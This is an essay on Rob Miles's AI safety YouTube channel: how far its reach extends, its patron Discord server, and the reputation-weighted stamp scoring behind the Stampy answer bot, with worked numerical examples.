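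The channel had about a thousand subscribers almost as soon as it opened in 2017. It had 145,000 according to the show notes for *Education & advocacy for AI safety w/ Rob Miles*, an AGI Show interview that Soroush Pour recorded in November 2023 and published in March 2024. The number in 2021 was presumably between the two.

The same notes list Miles's top video at about 600,000 views, but Greenberg said on Clearer Thinking in May 2021 that some of the videos had close to a million. View counts rarely fall, so it is very unlikely that any video on Miles's own channel was near a million then, two and a half years before the notes. Greenberg may have been thinking of Computerphile, or rounding up generously. Miles didn't correct him, and replied that he wasn't surprised people wanted to hear about AI safety, since he thought it was the most interesting topic in the world "by a lot".

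### Habryka's 15%

In the 2020 report, Habryka also wrote that "it would not surprise me if more than 15%" of the people introduced to AI alignment in the previous year had found it through Miles's channel.

Habryka's remark is a weaker claim than it looks, because a person can find a figure unsurprising without expecting it. He could have said the same thing while thinking that the true share was probably 8%. He gave no data for the remark, and he said he was very unsure how much engagement the views represented.

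The answer also depends a lot on what counts as being introduced to alignment. In an invented example that ignores older videos, four new videos get 100,000 views each and the average viewer watches two of them, so they reach 200,000 people. If one in five had never come across alignment before, the channel introduced 40,000 people to it. That would be 15% of the total only if about 270,000 people worldwide discovered alignment that year. If a million did, perhaps because of a popular film or a run of news stories, Miles's share would be 4%.

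Miles's channel would look more influential under a stricter definition that counted only people who came to understand the alignment problem. Far fewer people do so each year than see a headline about dangerous robots, and a video explaining the problem is much more likely than a headline to help them understand it.

The 15% may exclude many of Miles's regular viewers, because his first subscribers came from Computerphile's audience. A viewer who learned about the stamp collector from Computerphile and subscribed to Miles afterwards was introduced by that channel.

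A fairly small survey could test the claim by asking people when and where they first came across alignment. If 30 out of 200 randomly chosen newcomers named the channel, the true share would probably be between 10% and 20%. Choosing whom to ask is harder. A survey of AI safety researchers would show how many of them Miles had recruited, which is what Habryka cared about most, but it would reveal little about everyone else who heard of alignment that year.

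If Miles is right that people cite the most impressive source they can, a survey would undercount the people he introduced to alignment. A researcher who discovered the subject on YouTube and read a book about it a month later might well credit the book. YouTube's viewing data wouldn't have this problem, but it couldn't show which viewers had already heard of alignment elsewhere.

In the show notes, Pour credits Miles with educating thousands of people, "including many now working on advocacy, policy, and technical research". A host introducing a guest is likely to be generous, and Pour gives no figure for "many". The claim is still some reason to think that a few viewers went on to work in these areas.

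If Habryka was right about the 15%, the channel could also more easily make the field grow too fast, which was the danger behind his 5% estimate. Habryka trusted Miles to introduce people to the subject carefully, but a video's publisher has very little control over who watches it. Miles had more influence over what the keenest viewers did next, and by early 2021 he was working on that.

### A place for viewers to go

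Miles told Greenberg that the channel was doing fairly well but didn't lead anywhere obvious. He thought many people enjoyed the videos and would have liked to do more, but "nothing immediately presents itself", so they went on with their lives, having gained only something interesting to talk about at dinner parties.

People who could get to Cambridge had a chance to discuss AI safety research in person. In the announcement for the University of Cambridge's *Engineering Safe AI*, a new series of AI safety meetups, the organizers invited people to a launch talk by Miles, whom they described as known from Computerphile and his own channel. They planned to follow it with more talks and reading groups on research papers.

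Most viewers could discuss the videos only in the comments under them. Miles said YouTube comments had improved but were still "kind of broken as a forum", because the software was bad at keeping track of conversations. So he started a server on Discord, a chat service where groups can split discussions into separate channels. At first he admitted only his Patreon supporters, and about a hundred had joined by the time of the interview. They talked about AI safety and recommended things to read, and some had started projects together.

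The hundred people on the server amounted to one for every thousand views of a typical video. They already cared enough to pay Miles, so their good conversations are only weak evidence that a larger, open server would work as well. While the server was limited to patrons, it also couldn't help the viewers Miles was worried about, who liked the videos but had never gone any further. He planned to let in more people gradually while keeping the standard of conversation high, and he thought he might have opened the server by the time the interview came out.

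### How Stampy worked

The main activity on the server was answering questions from YouTube. Viewers asked far more questions than Miles had time to answer well, so he built a bot called Stampy, named after the stamp collector.

Every few hours, Stampy took a question from the YouTube comments and posted it in a Discord channel. Members discussed it, and anyone who wrote an answer could ask Stampy to send it. Other members added a stamp emoji if they thought the answer was good enough. Once an answer had enough stamps, Stampy posted it on YouTube as a reply to the question.

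Miles had learned to explain things partly by answering strangers' questions on Reddit, and Stampy gave the members similar practice. They knew different amounts about AI safety, so the discussions also let them learn from each other.

Miles saw the replies as semi-official, and the stamps gave him some assurance of their quality. The value of a member's stamp depended on that member's score, which depended on the stamps other people had put on the member's own answers. If every stamp had counted equally, a few confident beginners could have approved a wrong answer. Greenberg compared the system to PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, in which a link from an important page counts for more than one from an obscure page. Miles agreed that it was the same idea.

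The definition is circular, because working out one member's score requires knowing everyone else's. Miles therefore treated the scores as unknowns in a system of linear equations, which was solved using the Python library NumPy. He fixed his own score at 1, so everyone else's ultimately depended on his judgement.

A simple version of such a system, reconstructed from Miles's description, looks like this:

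$$s_i = w_{iM} + \sum_j w_{ij}\, s_j$$

Here $s_i$ is member $i$'s score, and $w_{ij}$ is larger the more member $j$ has stamped member $i$'s answers. The equation multiplies $w_{ij}$ by $j$'s own score. Miles's score is 1, so his stamps contribute just $w_{iM}$.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are two active members, A and B. Miles and B have both stamped A's answers, while only A has stamped B's:

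$$A = 0.5 + 0.2B, \qquad B = 0.4A$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $A = 0.5 + 0.08A$, so A's score is about 0.54 and B's is about 0.22. When a newcomer with no score writes an answer, it needs stamps worth 0.7 before Stampy will send it. Neither A nor B can approve it alone, but their stamps are worth 0.76 together, so Stampy sends it. Miles could have approved it by himself. The newcomer now has a score too, because two people with scores stamped the answer.

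Miles told Greenberg he wasn't sure that fixing his own score was strictly necessary. It is necessary in this example, because without him the equations become $A = 0.2B$ and $B = 0.4A$, and both members must score zero. A different design could work without him. If each member's influence were divided entirely among the people they stamped, and A and B stamped only each other, the equations would be $A = B$ and $B = A$. Any two equal scores would then work, and the designer could choose their total. But those scores would reflect the group's taste, and Miles wanted his own idea of a good answer to count because it was his channel.

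Fixing Miles's score also makes it harder for friends to promote each other. In the simple version, two people who stamp only each other's answers both score zero, because none of the influence that starts with Miles reaches them. If a little does reach them, though, they can multiply it. If D gets 0.05 from other members and the two friends stamp each other heavily, so that $D = 0.05 + 0.9E$ and $E = 0.9D$, then D ends up with about 0.26 and E with about 0.24, each roughly five times what D received from outside. A system like this needs some limit on how much two people can raise each other's scores.

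Habryka had experimented with the same kind of scoring for LessWrong, a discussion forum he helped rebuild in 2017. *Improving on the Karma System* (2021), a LessWrong post about better ways to score contributions, includes his assessment. He thought the method would probably filter content better, but he worried that new users would lose an easy way to start taking part if their votes counted for nothing. The scores also keep shifting as people's reputations change, which makes it less rewarding to watch your points go up.

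These drawbacks probably mattered less for Stampy. Its main purpose was to keep bad answers off Miles's channel, and a new member whose stamp was worthless could still earn a score by writing an answer.

Oddly, Stampy gave people the power to judge answers because they were good at writing them. Someone who was excellent at spotting mistakes but never wrote anything would have had no influence. *Improving on the Karma System* proposes a more direct test, in which users gain influence when their ratings match those a moderator later gives after careful review. That would have suited Stampy in principle, with Miles as the moderator, but he had built the bot because he was short of time, and the reviews would have taken up more of it.

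Under either system, a wrong answer can be accepted if it convinces the people whose approval counts. Stamps measured how convincing Miles and the members he trusted found an answer, and in 2021 nobody could have checked the answers to many questions about AGI against the facts.

Volunteers later built a website that answers questions about AI safety. They announced it under the bot's name, Stampy, in AIsafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*, and invited anyone who wanted to discuss or help write the answers to join Miles's Discord server.
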